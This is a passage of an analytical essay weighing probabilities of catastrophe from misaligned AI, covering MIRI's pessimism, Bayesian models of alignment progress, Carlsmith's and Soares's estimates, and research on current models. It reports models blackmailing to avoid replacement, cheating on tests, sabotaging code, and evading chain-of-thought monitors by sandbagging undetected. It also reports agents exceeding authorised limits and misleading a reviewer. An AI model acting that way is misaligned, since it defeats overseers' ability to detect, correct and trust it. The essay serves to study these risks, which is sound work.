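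He doesn't think safety researchers make up for this. In his view, almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. Someone who can get funding that way has little reason to try a harder, more unpleasant problem on which they would probably fail.

Yudkowsky also says the field has no "recognition function", meaning a way to tell real progress from work that only looks like progress. Bridge builders have one, because a bad bridge falls down. But an alignment method that works on weak systems and fails on a superintelligence looks the same as one that works on both, until someone runs the superintelligence. He concludes that another billion dollars would produce "mostly noise", which would drown out what little progress people were making elsewhere. He writes that in a world that was going to survive, half the people entering string theory would have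 gone into alignment instead, and those in charge would be looking for the flaws in their own plans.

Yudkowsky's charge about researchers' motives is hard to test, and he offers no count of papers to support it. Researchers in every field prefer problems they can finish. Incentives have also changed since 2022, because a company whose AI agents break into other people's computers now has commercial reasons to control those agents.

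The complaint that the field can't recognise progress is stronger, because it would hold even if everyone's motives were excellent. But it also makes the field's failure to see progress weaker evidence that there has been none, which is awkward for Yudkowsky. Someone might have written down alignment's equivalent of the ReLU ten years ago without anybody noticing. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that he can tell when something isn't progress, even if most of the field can't. His argument would then depend heavily on the judgement of a few people, so it matters how they judged their own work.

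### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI has changed its mind about fundamental things before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment in about 2003.

In 2017 MIRI began a new set of projects and kept most of the work private. At the end of 2019 it still felt it was making "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They felt their progress was too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive.

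Soares did not know why the project had failed. He thought he and his colleagues might have carried it out badly, the subject might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. We could infer much about other researchers' chances only if the cause was inherent difficulty. The project had also tried to find foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, so its failure ruled out one possible way to avoid having to align neural networks but showed little about how hard aligning them is. The failed work on shutdown is also weak evidence about neural networks, because it concerned idealised agents. And because MIRI published little of the 2017 work, outsiders can't judge how good an attempt it was.

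Still, MIRI deserves some credit for announcing the failure. It was spending over $7 million a year and could have kept describing its progress as steady. The episode also partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint, since MIRI's own staff thought they were making progress a year before they gave up.

MIRI wrote in its 2020 update that its research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alignment proposals they had seen. They spent the next two years looking for better plans and discussing the problem with other researchers. Then ChatGPT appeared, and politicians and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

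MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become the institute's top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about people solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. It did not think such an agreement was likely, and it thought its policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, though more likely than any other plan it knew of.

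By then, Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that people should not try to align a superintelligence with their current abilities. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. One colleague disagreed with the change of strategy, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

MIRI has kept to the new strategy. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and reported that its technical governance team had six new papers at a machine-learning conference. That team studies questions such as how governments could monitor the chips used to train AI. After that summer's incidents and company leaders' calls for slower progress, MIRI wrote in a later post that "the global conversation on AI has begun." MIRI still supports a small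 amount of alignment research. Its pessimism about alignment is now based largely on its view of other people's work, and that work has changed a good deal since 2020.

### How much twenty years of failure proves

Failure is evidence that a problem is hard, and we can work out how strong the evidence is under given assumptions. Suppose someone starts with three possibilities and thinks them equally likely:

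- Alignment is easy, and researchers have a 20 per cent chance of solving it each year.
- Alignment is hard, and they have a 3 per cent chance each year.
- Nobody can solve it in the time available.

The chance of solving the problem within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, if it is easy, and 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14 per cent, if it is hard. The chance is zero for the third possibility, so the average over all three is 27 per cent.

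Suppose 20 years pass without a solution. The chance of this is 1.2 per cent if the problem is easy (0.8²⁰), 54 per cent if it is hard (0.97²⁰) and 100 per cent if it is unsolvable. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, the person multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and then scales the results to add up to 1. The probability that the problem is easy falls to almost zero, and the chance of a solution in the next five years falls to about 5 per cent.

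| Effort so far without a solution | Easy | Hard | Not solvable in time | Chance of a solution in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 27% |
| 2 years | 25% | 36% | 39% | 22% |
| 20 years | 0.7% | 35% | 64% | 5% |

So failure can lower an estimate a lot, but nearly all of the fall comes from ruling out the easy case. Failure is much weaker evidence about whether the problem is hard or unsolvable, and another 20 years without success would only bring the 5 per cent down to about 3. To get much closer to zero, the person has to start out more pessimistic. Someone who begins with 80 per cent on "not solvable in time" and 10 per cent on each of the other two cases starts with an 8 per cent chance of a solution in five years, which falls to about 1 per cent after 20 years of failure. That low figure is due partly to the record of failure and partly to the starting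 assumption.

The middle row of the table shows why people can draw such different conclusions from the same history. The field may have done much less than 20 years' worth of serious work in the past 20 years. In 2014 MIRI counted only about five people worldwide working full-time on the problem. If the field averaged 50 people over two decades and now has 500 (both numbers are made up), its total work so far equals two years of work at its current size. The chance of a solution in the next five years is then about 22 per cent.

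Yudkowsky would reject that way of counting. If most of the 500 work on problems that don't matter, today's field may have no more people doing useful work than the old one, and the figure stays near 5 per cent. An optimist can answer that much of the early work shouldn't count either, because researchers had no capable neural networks to study.

They also disagree about future effort. If AI systems let researchers do 25 years' worth of today's work in the next five, the chance of success rises to 44 per cent for someone who thinks past work amounted to two years, and to 19 per cent for someone who thinks it amounted to 20. Even 19 per cent is far above one chance in 200. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calls the risk from misalignment "very elastic to how much people try". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his view that political will for international coordination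 and heavy investment in safety could bring that risk down to 7 per cent.

The model leaves out partial progress because it records only whether anyone has solved the problem. Researchers who haven't solved it may still have learned that it is easier or harder than they expected, and the past two years have produced more evidence of that kind than the previous 20.

### Better behaviour from current models

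Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has made the clearest recent case that researchers are making progress on alignment. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever led a team at OpenAI that planned to solve the alignment of superintelligence in four years. The plan, described in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), was to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then have it solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI broke up the team in 2024, but Leike still favours the plan.

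In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike admits he was getting nervous in early 2025. Models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on tests and lying, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic measured the problem with automated audits, in which one AI puts the tested model in an awkward situation, such as working for an illegal online shop, and tries to make it misbehave, and another AI grades what happens. Scores improved steadily from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.5 in November. Training data made for the purpose reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's tests.

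Leike doesn't claim this solves the main problem. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, improving a model's score would feel like optimising for a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. His team also spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where answers can't be clearly marked right or wrong, and made little progress.

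A score near zero on one kind of test also doesn't mean the behaviour has gone. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month.

A pessimist would mostly dismiss the better scores, because developers keep training until the misbehaviour they can see goes away, so models will look better over time whether or not their motives improve. This is a fair objection to any single score, but it is less convincing against the whole pattern, since small amounts of training data improved behaviour across many situations that the auditing AI improvised. Many pessimists would have expected narrower fixes. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026)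 takes a middle position, saying that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

### What Hubinger thinks is still to come

Evan Hubinger works at the same company as Leike and is more worried. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He says that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would want on full reflection, he would probably pick Claude.

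Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty drawn by his colleague Chris Olah. Near the easy end, alignment is like building steam engines, where engineers could fix faults as they found them. Further along it is like the Apollo programme, and beyond that like settling P versus NP, a major open question in mathematics. Hubinger thinks people can handle the steam-engine version. He argues that researchers have seen very little evidence against the Apollo version, because they haven't yet reached the parts that would make alignment hard.

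In early 2024 he had put probabilities on three ways in which training might go catastrophically wrong:

| How the misalignment arises | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned agent by itself | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| Reward training brings out a bad character the model already knew how to play | 10–15% | Seen often, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
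| Reward training on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested |

The first row is good news. Developers made their models far larger and this danger did not appear, so Hubinger lowered his estimate.

The second row is more ambiguous. The misaligned characters found so far tend to write out their plans in plain words and behave like villains in fiction. Hubinger expects this to change as models improve. Training doesn't reward a weak model for playing a superintelligence, because it can't do so convincingly. A stronger model can, and a misaligned character based on how a real superintelligence might act would be much better at hiding.

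The last row is closest to MIRI's argument. Hubinger's example is training an AI to run a business. An AI that does this well over months has to acquire resources and stay in operation, so developers would be rewarding the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. He wrote that developers had not yet done much of this kind of training. If so, good results from current models are weak evidence about its effects. In 2026, he said that Anthropic still has no plan for controlling superintelligence.

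Pessimists could accept nearly all of this, though they would probably say Hubinger's numbers are too low. But he shows that someone can agree with them about what remains unsolved without treating the lack of a solution as near-proof that there won't be one.

### Reading a model's thoughts

If behaviour becomes an unreliable guide, researchers will need interpretability, the study of what a network's internal calculations mean. Hubinger hopes it will keep working when behavioural tests fail, because a more capable model may be better at behaving well during a test but no better at keeping the test out of its internal calculations.

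In 2022, Yudkowsky was scornful of the state of research on interpreting neural networks. He wrote that drawing graphs of a network's attention doesn't help if the question is "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" He also expected a network's contents to be too alien for people to understand, even if they could see them clearly.

Researchers can now make sense of some of a network's contents, such as the "villain" pattern that OpenAI's researchers found in misbehaving models. Leike reports a practical use of this kind of work at Anthropic. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which could make them look better than they are, so his colleagues used measurements of the models' internals to estimate how much this was affecting the results. They also found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to detect tests, and the final model was both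 less likely to detect them and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that test detection explains only a small part of the improvement.

This is progress on a problem Yudkowsky named, so I would expect a fair-minded pessimist to count it for something.

But none of these models was hiding a plan. Hubinger wants researchers to try a harder test, in which they build models whose misalignment shows up only in their internal workings and then see whether the tools can detect it.

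Researchers also have an easier way to follow a model's thinking. Most advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. This is how they caught many of the bad characters Hubinger describes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought is becoming less effective. By OpenAI's measurements, Astra behaves better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes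 carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text.

A model that misbehaves less has less misbehavior to disclose, which might explain part of the change. But that can't explain why the monitors missed misbehavior in tests where OpenAI asked Astra to misbehave. OpenAI says the results show the need for ways of checking alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

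AI models' reasoning could become harder to follow. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety researchers' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same parts of a network repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything down. The researchers were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

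This evidence favours the pessimists. Researchers had a useful tool that became less reliable as models improved, just when they needed it most. The better behaviour also did not guarantee that the next model would behave well, since OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorised limits. In an essay OpenAI published in September 2026, the author called for "extreme caution" and worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences of continued rapid progress.

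### AI systems as alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct test of Leike's plan, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In this study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and proposed training methods. They tried each method for about 30 minutes on a single chip, shared the results and moved on to the next idea, continuing for up to 48 hours. They were fixing small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate monitor checked their code before each run.

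Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect one. Raising a score from 40 to 70 out of 100, for example, would close half the gap. They combined the results of several tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a method that made no improvement on one test got zero overall. This made it harder for a method to score well by fixing only one symptom.

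On all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on another test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and it took them 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

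The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck. If the scores of 150 equally good methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. The improvements were also partial. In two runs aimed at reducing flattery, the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. The repaired models also scored lower at following instructions in all ten cases, though each drop was within the margin of error.

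Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what Leike has in mind. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on alignment, using some 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released, which had received its full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

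This is impressive, and few people would have expected it five years ago. For the earlier calculation, it is a reason to expect much more effort in the next five years than in the last five. But Yudkowsky's complaint about noise applies especially strongly here. Agents that cost $4 an hour can produce an enormous amount of research, and the study works because they can use benchmarks to identify which of it is good. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they were measurable, and contrast them with problems that nobody can reliably measure. Starting with measurable faults is sensible, but it is close to what Yudkowsky accused the field of doing.

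The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had just rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. No cheating attempt became a reported result. Bowkis, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that automated research is dangerous on problems with no benchmark because errors can get past flawed human judgement. A commenter on Leike's post adds that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model may all make the same one.

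Leike has a reasonable answer to part of this. He says people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They can check its work because it is in their own field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that people have "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, though he finds failure plausible. They would start with research they can test by experiment and use the results to help automate the more conceptual kind. Hubinger supports the plan but doesn't want to rely on it, because aligning the automated researcher might require solving some of the hard problems, and a race between companies might leave it too little time.

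### What could change a pessimist's mind

Pessimists discount each of these results on the grounds that the models are too weak, the faults are too easy to see, or no one has tested the tools on a system that is really trying to deceive. Each reason is sensible by itself, but together they raise the question of whether pessimists would accept anything short of an aligned superintelligence as evidence of progress.

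Probability theory limits how far a lack of progress can lower the estimate. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of what they would believe after good news and after bad news, weighted by how likely each is. If their estimate is 5 per cent and good news would leave it there, bad news must leave it there too. So someone who says that success with weak models is no evidence about superintelligence can't also treat failures with weak models as a reason to lower their estimate. This applies to the blackmail tests, and to some extent to the 20 years without a solution.

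A pessimist can give good news a little weight without contradiction. Suppose the results of 2025 and 2026 had a 90 per cent chance of appearing if alignment is easy, 70 per cent if it is hard and 60 per cent if nobody can solve it in time. The person who counts two years of past effort would raise their estimate from 22 to 26 per cent, and the person who counts 20 years would raise theirs from 5 to 6 per cent. They would agree on how strong the new evidence was and still be about as far apart as before.

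To move them further, researchers would need results that are likely in one of those worlds and unlikely in the others. One team could hide a dangerous goal in a model so well that its behaviour didn't reveal it, and another team could find the goal by examining the model's internals, then do the same with more capable models. Or researchers could keep correctly predicting how new kinds of training would change a model's motives. Yudkowsky sometimes responds to such evidence, as his hopeful reaction to the insecure-code experiment showed.

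## How separate reasons are combined into one probability

People who agree about the evidence still have to turn it into a probability. They usually split the future into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates together. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends a good deal on which steps people choose and how carefully they account for the earlier steps when estimating each later one.

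### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith made one of the best-known estimates of this kind while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he asked how likely AI systems are to seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen without extinction.

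He considered only systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. He then set out six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Soares later gave his own quick estimates for the same six.

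| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
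| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5 per cent. He thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10 per cent, although the six numbers in the report still multiply to about 5 per cent.

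He also tried other numbers for each premise. The result fell to about 1 per cent with low but plausible numbers and rose to about 40 per cent with high ones. His own best guess varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He doubled the estimate a year later, a change well within that range.

The 2070 deadline accounts for some of the optimism. Carlsmith gave a 35 per cent chance that nobody would be able to build these systems by then. If people can build them, the risk is about 8 per cent (5.1 divided by 0.65).

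His standard of safety is also fairly lenient. He counts a system as safe if it doesn't seek power in the situations it will actually meet, even if it would turn against people in others. This is one reason he gave a probability of only 40 per cent to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build, since developers can limit what a system can do and where they use it, as well as shape its goals.

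### Where Soares disagrees

Carlsmith's appendix shortens the argument to three premises. Soares gave his own probabilities for this shorter version in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares | Risk if only this figure changes to Soares's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 85% | 6% |
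| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Unsafe systems, once in use, disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 22% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% | |

Carlsmith and Soares differ most on whether unsafe systems, once in use, would go on to disempower humanity. Soares's figure is nearly five times Carlsmith's, and replacing Carlsmith's figure with it would alone raise the total risk from about 5 to 22 per cent. Their next largest difference is on how hard it is to build safe systems, where their figures differ by a factor of 2.7. They differ least on when AI will arrive, and using Soares's estimate for that alone would barely change the total.

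The largest disagreement is about what happens after somebody has made the mistake. Carlsmith saw a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human control. He thought people might well start responding effectively before the first led to the second. Soares thought few systems would be strong enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone, and that people would waste any warning they did get. Carlsmith found some of this persuasive. He said he had been considering a higher probability that a trillion-dollar failure would lead to a total loss of human control, because the two outcomes seemed more closely linked than he had assumed in his estimate.

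Soares's figures imply a 90 per cent risk if people can build such systems by 2070 (77 ÷ 85). He said most of the chance of survival came from people having more time than he expected, and that he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. He also thought 77 per cent was too low. His estimate from the six-premise version was 69 per cent, eight percentage points lower, because it split the same argument into smaller steps.

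### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares took this as a small demonstration of an error that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whom Yudkowsky accused of committing it, quotes his account in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). It involves three mistakes:

- People multiply the ordinary probabilities of the steps, when they should ask how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.
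- They overlook other routes to the same outcome that skip some of the steps.
- They prefer middling probabilities. If they list enough steps, they can make almost anything look unlikely, and a sceptic with a motive will be tempted to list more.

Yudkowsky's main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Trump won it in 2016.

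Suppose a forecaster gives such a candidate a 50 per cent chance at each of six stages and multiplies them to get a 1.6 per cent chance of passing all six. But suppose the 50 per cent is an average of two possibilities. There is a 10 per cent chance that the candidate is far stronger than he looks and passes each stage 95 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance that he is weak and passes each stage 45 per cent of the time. His chance at the first stage is still 50 per cent. If he passes four stages, though, he is probably one of the strong ones, and the forecaster should give him a 79 per cent chance at the fifth. His chance of passing all six is about 8 per cent, five times the first answer. The first answer was too low because the forecaster kept the chance at 50 per cent for every stage instead of raising it after each success.

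Kaufman accepted that people make these mistakes but denied that he had. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was to work. Kaufman pointed out that his probabilities were conditional and that he had wanted the answer to be yes. He also defended the method by comparing it to business practice. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete the steps towards a purchase, and he said they do much better when they estimate each step separately than when they guess the total.

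### The charge against Carlsmith's report

Soares argued that anyone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50 per cent, so an argument with n steps will produce a final probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is between these figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4 per cent. Soares worried that the format of the argument mostly determined the answer.

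This is suggestive, but two of Carlsmith's numbers were 80 and 95 per cent, which aren't especially middling. A failure to think conditionally could also explain only part of the gap. Suppose Carlsmith had ignored the "if" completely and given the ordinary probability of each premise. The chance of all six being true still couldn't exceed 40 per cent, the chance of the least likely one. In the three-premise version the limit is 20 per cent, so in neither case could this mistake take his numbers to 77 per cent.

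The missing routes don't fully explain the difference either. Carlsmith could think of some, such as people releasing a dangerous system by accident or building one out of scientific curiosity, but he didn't think they made up close to half of the risk. If he is right, counting them would less than double his estimate, so much of the difference between 5 and 77 percent must come from the judgements about each premise. Soares might answer that the tendency to pick middling numbers had distorted those judgements too, but he would then have to show why the true figure for each premise is higher.

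Carlsmith had tried to guard against the fallacy with two checks. The first was the three-premise version, which also gave about 5 per cent, but that agreement is weak evidence because he had deliberately made the two versions consistent. The second was to reverse the premises, so that readers estimated the chances of things going well. People would avoid the catastrophe if nobody could build the systems (35 per cent), or if safe ones weren't much harder to build (65), or if the unsafe ones didn't disempower humanity (80). The chance of at least one of these is about 95 per cent.

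Soares objected that this kept the bias. Catastrophe still required every step to go wrong, so middling probabilities would still favour survival. He wanted Carlsmith to try an argument in which survival required every step to go right. For example, he supposed that surviving to 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would put the chance of survival at only 22.5 per cent. He said the hard part is reconciling the two ways of setting up the argument.

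Carlsmith replied that some claims really do need several things to happen. He gave the example of someone winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Forecasters should multiply the probabilities in that case and accept the low result. They need to judge where an argument naturally divides, and if something links the steps, they should make it a separate premise. In the election example, they would first ask whether the candidate is much stronger than he looks. Carlsmith thought the AI argument had at least two natural parts (advanced AI arrives, and everybody dies as a result) and probably three.

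He also struggled to name what would link them, since the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how soon AGI arrives or how well governments respond. His best candidate was that "Eliezer is right about stuff", meaning that evidence for one of Yudkowsky's claims would make the others more credible.

He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. This is probably his best reply, because it applies to every argument that starts with a list of things that must go right.

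### Soares's list of hurdles

In July 2022 Soares published such a list. Posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he complained that people thought he saw catastrophe as a small target that humanity would somehow manage to hit. He believes that survival is the small target. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90 per cent within our lifetimes, and listed what has to go right to avoid it:

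- In the wider world, there has to be a way to use early AGI to stop anyone else from destroying everything. A leading organisation has to know about it, accept it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments have to avoid getting in the way.
- In the research, people working on alignment need a central part in building the AGI. They have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without an AGI to study.
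- Inside the organisation, the team has to care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and notice signs of danger. It also has to avoid splitting up or leaking its methods.

The list has about 15 items, and Soares gives none of them a probability, but he could be quite hopeful about every item and still reach a 90 per cent chance of dying. If the items are independent hurdles and each has an 85 per cent chance of being cleared, the chance of clearing all 15 is about 9 per cent.

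The obvious objection is that Soares's argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Carlsmith listed things that must go wrong and got a low risk, while Soares listed things that must go right and got a high one. If the first few things do go right, the world is probably better at handling such problems than Soares thought, so he should raise his estimate of the chance that the rest will too.

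Soares raised this objection himself and accepted the point about correlation. He said the problems are linked, mainly through how competent humanity is. If people handle one well, they will probably handle the others well. So survival is more likely than the product of the separate chances, and listing more problems can't push his estimate below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. But he thought that chance was small. His evidence included the American government's early response to Covid, when it blocked private testing, and the small share of AI researchers working on what he sees as the lethal problems.

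### What correlation does to the arithmetic

Suppose there are ten hurdles and people have a 70 per cent chance of clearing each. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent.

Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the world is competent and clears each hurdle 95 per cent of the time. To keep the average at 70 per cent, the other worlds must clear each hurdle 63.75 per cent of the time, since 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 63.75 = 70. The chance of clearing all ten is then:

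- from competent worlds: 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ = 12.0%
- from the others: 0.8 × 0.6375¹⁰ = 0.9%
- in total: 12.9%

The probability for each hurdle taken alone is 70 per cent in both cases, but the chance of survival is more than four times as high in the second. Almost all of that chance comes from the competent worlds.

| Number of hurdles | Independent, 70% each | Same average, one-in-five chance of a competent world |
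|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 24% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 7% |

Going from ten hurdles to twenty cuts the independent estimate by a factor of 35, but the correlated one by slightly less than half. If a competent world were certain to clear every hurdle, the correlated estimate could never drop below 20 per cent, however many hurdles were added, which is the floor Soares had in mind.

His estimate therefore depends much less on the 15 items than on whether humanity will become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about other things. He says this is the one variable that could overturn his whole argument. The example shows how sure he would have to be that humanity won't become that competent. Say a competent world has a 95 per cent chance of clearing each of ten hurdles, and an incompetent world has a 50 per cent chance at each, which leaves it almost no chance of clearing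 all ten. The overall chance of survival is then 5 per cent if the probability of a competent world is about 8 per cent. For the chance of survival to be as low as Yudkowsky's one in 200, that probability has to be about 0.7 per cent.

Covid is a good reason to expect a poor response to AI, but it is only one bad performance. The evidence from the summer of 2026 is mixed, because companies paused training and shelved a model but no government stopped anyone from building a superintelligence. Someone could put the chance of a competent response at 10 per cent, or even 5, on that record. A figure below 1 per cent would need much more evidence than either Covid or 2026 provides.

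### How necessary the hurdles are

Besides the problem of correlation, multiplying the chances in a list like this assumes that failing any one hurdle is fatal, which Carlsmith doubted for the shorter version. Soares concedes that some items can substitute for each other. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation.

If missing a hurdle is fatal only half the time, people survive a hurdle with a 70 per cent chance of success 85 per cent of the time (70 plus half of the remaining 30). Their chance of surviving ten independent hurdles is then 20 per cent instead of 2.8. Including the one-in-five chance of a competent world raises it to 26 per cent. All of these figures assume the same 70 per cent chance of clearing each hurdle. Relaxing the assumption that every hurdle is essential raised the estimate more than allowing for correlation did.

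One commenter on Soares's post, titotal, pointed out that the list relies on an unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's at MIRI, replied that an AGI would soon be capable enough, because evolution never selected people for scientific ability and human intelligence is therefore a low bar. He may well be right, but any chance that he is wrong should raise the estimated chance of survival. Another commenter said the model also leaves out the possibility of a warning shot followed by a huge effort to avert disaster.

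### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, also start from survival. But where Soares lists things that must all go right, they list four things of which any one would be enough:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
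- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

They compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and humanity is destroyed only if the holes line up. To calculate the risk, they multiply together the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They repeat the calculation for several sets of opinions about those chances.

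| Outlook | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, which makes the pessimist's total risk 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think every layer faces serious problems, so they reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. They argue that even if there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity, there is a 20 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. Alignment and oversight together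 would then have to work at least 75 per cent of the time to keep the total risk under 5 per cent.

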